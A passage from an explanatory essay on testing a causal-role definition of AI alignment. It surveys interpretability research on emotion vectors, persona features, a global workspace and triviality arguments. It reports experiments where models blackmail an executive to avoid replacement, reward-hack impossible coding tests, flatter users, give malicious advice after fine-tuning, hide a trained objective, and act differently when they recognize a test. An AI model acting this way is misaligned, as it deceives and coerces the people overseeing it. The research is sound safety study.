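The designers of this network gave each variable its own units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that learned a similar task from examples, researchers found no groups of units that matched the two variables, but did find the variables after rotating the layer's coordinates. Suppose one unit holds the sum of two quantities and another holds their difference. Swapping either unit disturbs both quantities, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each quantity its own coordinate, which a researcher can swap separately. A rotation changes the description only modestly, whereas an arbitrarily complex translation map can make almost any network fit almost any model.

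### Scoring an imperfect match

The hand-built network meets the condition exactly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) calls a perfect match unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers measure how close a network comes. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same answer:

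IIA = (swaps on which the two answers agree) / (all swaps tested)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which a network with two true-or-false inputs answers all four combinations correctly. The simple model has two internal variables, each with 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs, which makes 32 swaps. The network's answer differs from the model's on six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 26/32, or 81.25%. The researchers then trained the network to match the model's answers after swaps, which raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's four ordinary answers.

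IIA equals ordinary test accuracy when the base and the source are always the same input. Both are averages, so they can hide a rare but disastrous failure. *Causal Abstraction* lets researchers choose which interventions count and how to combine the results, and mentions an alternative measure that uses the largest error instead of the average. The largest error matters more for a system that could do serious harm, but it is much harder to estimate from a sample.

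### A test for each clause

Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for saying that a state represents something: it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state can be wrong. The assistant who bought apples for a boss who prefers oranges met all three, since his record of the boss's tastes usually guided his errands and was mistaken in this case. A definition of alignment by causal role requires more, because it also says what must cause the state and how the state must combine with others. Here is how a researcher could test a candidate for the "goal" in such a definition:

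| Clause | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream causes: the principals' wishes set the goal | Change their instructions and leave the rest of the input alone. Then keep the instructions and change which answer earns a reward | The candidate state ignores the instructions or follows the reward |
| Links to other states: goal and beliefs together cause the choice | Swap in the goal from one input and the beliefs from another | The choice does not fit the new combination |
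| Downstream effects: the choice causes the action | Swap in the choice from another input and hold the goal and beliefs fixed | The action stays the same |
| Removal: without the goal, behavior stops following the principals' wishes | Ablate the goal, then ablate random units for comparison | The system still grants the wishes, or the random ablation does as much damage |

The removal test follows from the other clauses. If the goal causes the choice and nothing else can replace it, then removing the goal should stop the system from doing what its principals want. The system should still be able to use grammar and do arithmetic. Otherwise, the researcher may have just broken the network.

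Barez and colleagues measure necessity by dividing performance after ablation by performance before it, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an assistant that chooses between two answers gives users the one they want 90% of the time. If ablation leaves it guessing, it will still choose the answer they want half the time, and the necessity score will be 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44, even though the goal is completely gone. The score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how well guessing would do.

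To measure sufficiency, they replace everything outside the candidate mechanism with reference values and check how much of the behavior remains. They report that an identified mechanism typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behavior and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. Most methods for tracing such mechanisms explain how a model produces a single token (a word or part of a word). A goal that guides a long task affects thousands of tokens, so it is especially hard to test this way.

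Even a perfect sufficiency score would not establish the fifth generalization in the definition of alignment, which says that no other state can interfere. The test shows only that the system can do without its other states on the inputs tested, and those states might still interfere on an input that activates them.

### Right answers by the wrong route

The four-bit network shows how an intervention can mislead by putting a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose a researcher sets its last two units to (1,1) while the first pair matches. Under the translation map, equal units mean a matching pair, so the simple model predicts an output of 1. But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs 0. This doesn't refute the simple model, because no input makes both units positive.

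Copying values from real runs avoids this mistake, since each copied value occurs on some input. But in a large network, a swap can still combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network. The paper calls a shift "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways, parts of the network that are otherwise dormant.

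In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built such pathways into four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she" after an opening such as "The king from Paris said that". Each added pathway had a threshold slightly above the highest value it received on any test prompt, so it stayed off and did not affect the model's decisions. An intervention could push the value above the threshold and turn the pathway on. The researchers could then turn the pathway off and see whether the answer changed back, which told them whether the intervention had succeeded for the wrong reason.

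On the pronoun task, two standard measures of how far altered activations lie from natural ones did worse than chance at catching these false successes, because interventions that worked through a hidden pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than other interventions did. Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They limited each later unit to the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

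Automated searches made the problem worse. Researchers often use an algorithm to find the direction in activation space whose swap best produces the predicted answers. When Liu and Chen ran such a search on the pronoun task, in models with pathways that the check could detect, the effect came mostly from the planted pathway in 81–100% of the search's successes. The algorithm selects swaps by the answers they produce, regardless of how they produce them.

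These pathways were artificial, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on the "is" or "are" task with one type of search, but Liu and Chen had excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from that search. Neither figure counts pathways that keep every unit within its normal range.

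The planted pathways also matter for a definition of alignment. Each can change a model's choice but has no detectable effect on the test prompts, and the fifth generalization rules out such mechanisms.

### A sample of the role

Even the four-bit network allows many interventions. It has 16 inputs, so there are 256 ways to choose a base and a source for B₁, another 256 for B₂, and 4,096 ways to swap both variables at once from separate sources. A computer can check all of these, but a language model allows far too many interventions to check, so researchers can only sample a causal role, just as testers can only sample behavior.

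The sample may also be too narrow. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are related in the same way. If she uses the simple model above, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, then the state that psychologists had called "the second pair matches" represented at most that two faces matched. Likewise, activations that track a user's wishes in coding tasks may not track them when the user asks for medical advice.

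A sample of interventions can support predictions that a sample of outputs cannot. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others, who used internal variables to predict when language models would get new versions of a task right. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Models tended to succeed when they applied a procedure they already used to the new input. If the same held for goals, a researcher could check whether an unfamiliar request activates the usual goal state before relying on the model's answer.

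### Can interpretability verify alignment?

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that advanced AI needs governance mechanisms that "can verify internal alignment, not just behavioral compliance", and that mechanistic interpretability can provide the evidence. It proposes that developers design networks for inspection, with separable modules and permanent records of which internal mechanisms produced each decision. Auditors and certification bodies could then repeat standard intervention tests on every new version, and insurers could use the results to price risk.

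One of their examples is an auditor who checks that a model's "bias detection circuits" activate appropriately across demographic groups. Like a probe, this check alone doesn't show whether the circuits affect who gets a loan. To test that, the auditor would also have to change the circuits' output and see whether the decisions change.

Sengupta and colleagues say that activation patching does not yet scale to the most advanced models, and they cite work suggesting that several explanations may fit the same behavior equally well. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive explanation that would fail under scrutiny gives auditors false confidence. Because these problems are unsolved, "verify" is too strong a word for what interpretability can currently do.

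Barez and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that mechanistic analysis supports stronger claims than other methods about how a model produces its behavior, but that it is resource-intensive, often incomplete and does not guarantee control. They consider it most necessary for finding intentions that outputs do not reveal, confirming that a model lacks a capability, and providing guarantees that extend beyond the tested inputs. But an incomplete analysis is least adequate for these same tasks. Showing that no hidden mechanism exists requires accounting for the whole network, and current methods usually account for only part of one behavior.

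Their assessment fits the evidence better. A single experiment can refute the claim that a system is aligned in the functional sense by finding a state that overrides the goal on an input the system could actually receive, but no comparable experiment can confirm the claim. Designing networks for inspection might make the claim easier to support by leaving fewer places where such a state could go undetected. Until developers can show that it does, an auditor can certify only that a particular state passed particular intervention tests on a stated range of inputs.

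## What have experiments found about internal states that drive misaligned behavior?

Since 2025, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have found internal states that make their companies' language models more or less likely to misbehave. They varied the inputs that should activate a state, changed the state directly, and recorded what the model did. These are several of the experiments that a causal-role definition of alignment requires, although the researchers were not testing such a definition.

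### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, they had Claude write short stories in which a character feels that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They told Claude not to use the word or its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.

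The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token of each story onward, when the emotion should be apparent. To get the vector for "desperate", they averaged the activations over the desperate stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, because those directions could distort the measurement.

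They then checked what activates the vectors. In one test, they changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's own summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to life-threatening levels.

The Tylenol result is better evidence than the stories because only a number changes, which makes the result harder to explain by vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears. Averages of these vectors matched new stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. So a model's success with the stories doesn't show that it represents emotions in any richer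 way than static word vectors do, even though the stories were written without naming the emotion.

### Preferences and blackmail

To find out whether the model uses the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues first looked at its preferences. They wrote 64 activities, asked the model to choose between each pair, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

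The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player with a 212-point lead wins about 77% of the time. Across the 35 vectors tested, a vector's correlation with preference closely predicted how much steering with it changed the scores (r = 0.85). So the vectors carry information that the model uses, which a probe alone could not have shown. However, these are stated preferences, and a model may act differently from how it answers a questionnaire.

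The blackmail test looked at actions. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized this scenario as a test too readily to blackmail anyone, so the researchers used an earlier, unreleased snapshot. They steered it at a strength of 0.05, which means that the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation vector in the same layer. (In the preference test the strength was 0.5.)

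| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The paper gives 22% as the unsteered rate in this scenario, but Anthropic's summary gives it as the rate across a set of similar scenarios. None of the figures apply to the released model.

There is also some evidence that desperation contributes to the blackmail that occurs without steering. The researchers wrote six variants of the scenario and ran each 50 times. The "desperate" vector was generally more active in the variants that led to more blackmail, though six variants are very few and the match was imperfect. The drop from 22% to 0% also supports this.

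Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail was most common when the researchers steered toward "angry" at a strength of about 0.025, and it became less common at higher strengths. At 0.1 the model wrote furiously and told the whole company about the affair, so it had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. The researchers think extreme anger disrupted its planning, so the lower blackmail rate at that strength doesn't show that the model behaved better. The result also suggests that the effect of anger depends on other states. A definition of anger's role would then have to mention those states, just as the role of one variable in the four-bit network depended on the other.

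An emotion's pleasantness poorly predicted its effect on blackmail. Steering the model toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering it away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then wrote confidently about its threats and expressed few moral doubts.

### Cheating without visible desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. The model could say so or cheat, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. Such cheating is called reward hacking. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered toward it, both at a strength of 0.1. This difference overstates the effect of adding desperation to an unaltered model, because the 5% figure comes from a model steered away from it.

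In one task, the model had to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that Python's built-in function could not meet. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of runs. At a steering strength of 0.05, it cheated in every run when the researchers steered it toward "desperate" and in none when they steered it away. In one of these runs, the model noticed that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total. Its program checked ten numbers for even spacing and then applied the formula, which would give a wrong answer for any list that broke the pattern later.

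The model's written reasoning in that run was orderly and showed no sign of desperation. When the researchers instead steered away from "calm", the model cheated just as often but filled its reasoning with capital letters and openly asked whether it was supposed to cheat. Someone reading the first transcript could still find the shortcut in the code, but could not tell from the text that a desperation vector had made it more likely. A purely behavioral description therefore leaves out an internal state that explains the behavior.

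Steering toward "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed that his paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but with "loving" added at a strength of 0.1 it praised his gift. Steering away from "loving" made the model more blunt. None of these directions improved the model's behavior in every respect, so the results don't support simply making models calm.

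### What makes an emotion "functional"

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behavior that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that arise from the model's abstract representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that the model feels anything.

A philosophical functionalist would want more than this. She would first specify desperation's causal role and then ask whether anything in the model plays it. Sofroniew and colleagues instead started with a word, extracted a vector for it, and looked for the vector's effects. They found causes, such as threats and failed tests, and effects, such as blackmail and cheating, but established little about what comes in between. In people, desperation usually involves wanting something badly and believing that there are few ways left to get it. The steering results don't show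 which goals or beliefs the vector acts through.

It is also unclear whose desperation the vector represents. In one blackmail run, the vector became very active when the model read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his secret, and it was active again when the model planned its threat. The researchers found that the model uses the same vectors for the user, fictional characters and the Assistant, the character it plays in conversations. It has separate vectors for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's, but neither set is reserved for the Assistant.

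The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, rather than keeping a lasting record of the Assistant's mood. The researchers looked for a lasting record by training a probe on dialogues in which some characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

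A functionalist can accept this. A language model can use earlier parts of a conversation each time it produces a token. Someone who rereads a note every minute can stick to a plan without keeping it in mind, and a model might maintain a mood in the same way. The mood's realizer would then include the earlier text and the mechanism that retrieves it, and the vector the researchers isolated, which becomes active at each step, would be only part of it.

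Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares the vectors with emotions in biological systems, which reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. He finds that Claude's vectors change its output without this reorganization. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete emotions. Both are fair criticisms of the word "emotion", but requiring a model to meet a biological standard risks the chauvinism Block warned about. Preventing blackmail requires knowing what the state does in the model, even if it doesn't affect how fast the model makes decisions.

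Researchers can trace some emotional effects in more detail. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* identified the components that produce expressions of six basic emotions in LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, and induced those expressions with over 99% accuracy by adjusting the components. Expressing an emotion is much simpler than deciding to blackmail someone, which the Anthropic researchers expect to involve many other states.

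### A persona behind many kinds of bad behavior

The "desperate" vector affects what a model does in a difficult moment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found internal states that affect a model's behavior much more generally. They were investigating emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered in GPT-4o. After Betley's team fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code, it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

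Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also found the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and in o3-mini, a reasoning model that they rewarded for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes said it had a "bad boy persona".

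To find the internal cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of components, only a few of which are active at once. Each component, or latent, has its own direction, so researchers can steer with it. They searched 2.1 million latents as follows:

1. They measured how active each latent was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning.
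2. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, and kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models away from each of the ten, to see whether their answers improved.

The strongest was latent 10, which they named the "toxic persona". It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Adding it to the original model caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers. Several of the other ten related to sarcasm.

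The researchers suggest that models learn many personas, including bad ones, from the text they first train on, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad personas because they make such advice more likely. The model then also shows those personas' other behavior. Looking for a common cause helps because, from behavior alone, giving bad advice about brakes and recommending a bank robbery look like two separate dispositions, and the first gives no reason to expect the second.

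The toxic persona latent can also become more active before misaligned behavior appears. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, its activity had already clearly risen, although the model still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. This fits Putnam's comparison with polio, since doctors can find the virus in a patient who has no symptoms yet. But a more active latent is not in itself misalignment under the functional-role definition. The definition rules out states that can change the system's choices, and at 5% the researchers had not seen the latent change any.

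The increase in latent 10 also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, though this is weaker evidence because the researchers had selected the latent by studying nine of the misaligned models. No single latent reproduced the full pattern of behavior in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering toward the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues say that researchers may have to trace whole circuits to learn how these states interact, and that their own search was fairly easy because they already knew which misbehavior to look for.

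The misalignment was easy to reverse. A model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers about 0.1% of the time after 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. In a broader test, however, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found many stories about villains and domination. Since each network has its own activations, these results are some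 evidence that a persona can have the same role in different networks even though its realizers differ.

### States that a model can report

Sofroniew and Wang both found a state and then described what it does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started instead from a role, which they took from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain has many specialized processes, and that a person becomes aware of information when it enters a workspace that many of those processes can read. For example, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plan to go shopping is accessible in this way, but the circuits that adjust your posture are not.

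The researchers looked for states in Claude with five properties. The model can report them, call them up when told to, and use the same one for many different tasks. It also reasons with them, but most of its processing doesn't use them. This list has the form of a functional definition because none of the properties specifies what the states are made of. The researchers take no position on whether such states involve experience.

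They searched with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ of the network, they computed a matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ changes h_final. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. Combining J_ℓ with the matrix that turns the final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the "spider" direction, for example, makes the model more likely on average to say "spider", immediately or later.

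To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how far the activations extend along each concept's direction and exchange the two values. If the values for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 1, they become 1 and 3, and the rest of the activations stay the same. The model normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after this swap it answered 6. Neither animal's name appears in the sentence or the answer, so the model must have computed "spider" as an intermediate step. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

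Another experiment tested whether different processes can read the same state. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whether the sentence was about the country's capital, language or continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. In a larger set of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures occurred where the lens had barely detected the original concept.

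The swaps also showed that some tasks depend little on the workspace. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. When they asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Removing the most active workspace directions ruined performance on questions that require several silent steps, but had almost no effect on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive.

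These experiments test more of a concept's causal role than the emotion or persona studies. They examine what puts the concept into the workspace, how it combines with the rest of the task, what it affects and what happens without it. Some of the success at reporting is built in, because the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. The reasoning results are more surprising. For 90 questions with an intermediate step, the researchers took an independently found representation of that step and split it into a workspace part, with roughly 10–15% of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the workspace part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers kept the remainder from acting through the workspace, the 28% fell to 6%.

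### A hidden objective

Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to a model with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues had created the model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study of whether outside teams could discover such a goal. Some teams could only question the model, while others could also examine its internals. Marks and colleagues had taught the model that the automated graders used to train AI systems have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They had also trained it to satisfy these biases and to hide from users that it was doing so.

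Gurnee and colleagues read the workspace of a model that had learned a secret goal, just before it answered ordinary questions. The words "reward" and "bias" were regularly among the 25 strongest, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model that had not learned the goal. An older method, which reads the activations without correcting for differences between layers, detected neither word in the secret-goal model, so the model looked normal.

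This result comes only from reading activations, so it has the same weakness as a probe. To show that the "reward" and "bias" states drive this model's behavior, a researcher would have to remove them and check whether the model stops adding chocolate to its recipes. The lens does show that training on a secret objective changed the model's activations in a way that is detectable even when the objective is unrelated to the question.

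The difference matters for interpreting results from a second model. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained it first on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, and then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and found words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in its workspace as it began to answer. They interpret these words as a sign of deceptive intent. But the words were already common after the model had trained on the documents, before it had practiced cheating, so they might partly reflect the documents' content.

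### Recognizing a test

The group did intervene in the blackmail scenario, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. As the model read the emails, words such as "leverage", "threat", "survival", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace before it had written anything. The researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words such as "scenario" and "simulation", then ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

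Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns systems whose behavior depends on a signal that they are in a test. In this experiment, the researchers found such a signal inside a commercial model and changed the model's behavior by removing it. The effect was modest, since in the other 167 runs the model still did not attempt blackmail, and it often explained that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. The researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one, so some of the 13 attempts could be due to general damage from the intervention.

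Monitoring the workspace would not catch all misbehavior. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model may carry out well-practiced misbehavior without using the workspace, just as it continues a Spanish passage without using the word "Spanish". The lens also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single token.

### Which parts of the definition have researchers tested?

The four cases establish different things:

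| State | What the evidence establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion vectors (Sofroniew and colleagues) | A temporary state influences conduct | Which goals and beliefs it acts through |
| Persona latents (Wang and colleagues) | A general persona influences many kinds of conduct | How the latents combine with each other and with other states |
| "Reward" and "bias" in the model by Marks and colleagues | A trained-in objective leaves a readable mark | Whether the marked states drive the conduct |
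| Workspace directions (Gurnee and colleagues) | Some states are available for report and reasoning | Whether any of them is a goal that follows the principals' wishes |

None of the studies tests all the roles in the definition of alignment. The largest gap concerns the first generalization, which requires a goal that varies with what the principals want. All four cases concern states that can make a model misbehave or that it can report, and none identifies a state that records what the user wants and guides the model's choices because it does so. The reversal of emergent misalignment shows only that retraining changed the model's answers. This doesn't establish the second generalization, that correction changes the goal, because a model that had learned to hide its persona could give the same answers.

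The studies bear most directly on the fifth generalization, which says that no other state can change the system's choice. The "desperate" vector, the toxic persona and the recognition of a test all changed what a model did. But the first two results come mainly from steering, and a vector that causes blackmail when a researcher adds it counts against the model only if some real input could make that vector equally active. The experiment on test recognition is harder to dismiss, because the researchers removed the model's suspicion that the situation was fake, and the model may have no such suspicion in real use.

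## Could any network be made to fit the definition?

The researchers who studied Claude and GPT-4o had to choose which directions in a network's activations to count as its states. A definition of alignment by causal role leaves that choice open, because it requires only that some states have the right causes and effects. Putnam helped to found functionalism but had turned against it by the time he wrote *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that almost any object already matches any program under some description. If he was right, Block's hobbyist didn't need to rearrange the economy of Bolivia to make it match his own mind.

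### A rock that matches a drink machine

John Searle similarly claimed that some pattern in the movements of an ordinary wall's molecules must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea further back to the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss.

As an example of the trick, suppose someone puts the same five coins as before into the drink machine, and also lays five matching coins on a warm rock, one a minute, as the rock cools.

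| Coin | Machine's state afterwards | Rock's temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | S1 | 30.0° |
| Nickel | S2 | 29.1° |
| Dime | S1 | 28.3° |
| Nickel | S2 | 27.6° |
| Nickel | S1 | 27.0° |
| Dime | S1 | 26.5° |

Let "S1" mean that the rock is at 30.0, 28.3, 27.0 or 26.5 degrees, and let "S2" mean that it is at 29.1 or 27.6. Under these labels the rock goes through the same states as the machine, in the same order, and each state helps to cause the next. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the trick depends on labeling the states after the fact. The trick works for any program as long as the object is never in exactly the same state twice. Putnam argued that ordinary objects never repeat a state exactly, because their surroundings constantly affect them.

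The rock doesn't deliver drinks, and Putnam accepted that an object has to produce the right outputs before it can match a program that has outputs. But he argued that any object with the right outputs would match every program that produces them, whatever happened inside it, so functionalism would reduce to behaviorism. For alignment, this would mean that Assistants 1 and 3, which give the same answers for different reasons, have the same internal roles.

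### Structure comes too cheaply

The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued the year before that physics reveals only the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related and not what they are like in themselves. Newman replied that any collection of things has any structure one likes, provided it has enough members.

In a family of four, a grandmother is the parent of a mother, who is the parent of two daughters. Any four pebbles, A, B, C and D, can be listed in the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (B, D). If any list of pairs counts as a relation, the pebbles stand in a relation with exactly the structure of the family. So if we are told that some relation among the pebbles has this structure, we learn only that there are enough pebbles.

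A Ramsey sentence also begins with "there are", so it is open to Newman's objection if the theorist removes too many words from the theory. Lewis removed the mental terms but kept the word "causes" with its ordinary meaning. The pebbles on the list do not affect one another, so they would not satisfy a causal theory. But someone who applies Lewis's method still has to choose which physical conditions to group as one state, and Putnam's labels for the rock depend on that freedom.

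### Chalmers's two conditions

David Chalmers answered Putnam in the 1990s by asking what the object would have done in other circumstances. If the customer had started with a dime, the drink machine would have stayed in S1. The rock would still have cooled to 29.1 degrees, which is labeled S2. A program describes every possible run, so an object that matches only one run doesn't implement it.

Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak. An object might contain a clock, which always ticks through the same sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. A theorist can let each dial position stand for a different starting state of the program. For each position and tick, she works out which state the program would have reached and labels that combination of dial and clock with it. Her labels are then correct for every possible start. If the object also records its inputs,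 she can do the same for programs that have inputs.

He therefore added that each component of a computation, such as a memory cell, has to correspond to a separate part of the object and have the right effects on the other parts. To implement a program with ten on-off cells, an object needs ten parts that respond correctly to one another in all 1,024 possible combinations. Neither a rock nor a clock with a dial has such parts.

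*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* replies to Putnam differently, by counting how many independent outputs a system gives in response to different inputs. Relabeling the movements of a wall's molecules doesn't make them independent of one another, so a wall scores almost zero. This is a good reason to exclude walls. But a neural network gives many different outputs, and the count doesn't show which of several programs it is running.

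### A theorem about neural networks

Interpretability researchers already follow Chalmers's advice to a large extent. They use interchange interventions to test what a network would have done if one of its states had been different, and they assign each variable in the simple model its own part of the network. But they usually let the translation map define the parts. They apply a reversible function φ, such as a rotation, to a layer's activations to get an equally long list of new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and apply the inverse of φ to get activations back.

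Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any network then matches any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as all finite strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
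3. In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with room to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations uniquely identify the input. A complicated enough φ can therefore recover the input from the activations, compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and store that value in its own coordinate. The remaining coordinates preserve the rest of the information. When a researcher swaps in a new value, the inverse of φ computes the answer the algorithm would now give and produces activations that lead to that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. All of the algorithm's steps take place in φ and its inverse, and the network provides only the final answer and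 the activations that identify the input.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs. For those swaps, the network gives the answers the algorithm predicts, and each variable has its own separate part once φ changes the coordinates. Chalmers's conditions therefore don't rule these maps out. Geiger and colleagues consider the result an even stronger argument than the earlier ones.

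Because of the fifth assumption, the theorem implies something close to Putnam's claim about programs with outputs, not that a badly behaved network is aligned under some map. If every map counts, a network whose outputs match those of an aligned system also has that system's internal roles. The functional-role definition would then admit every system that the behavioral definition admits, and there would be no point in examining the network's internal states. To avoid this, the definition has to restrict the maps.

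### Perfect scores for untrained models

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone can find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a neural network, φ, to make as many swaps as possible produce the result an algorithm predicts. They tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name.

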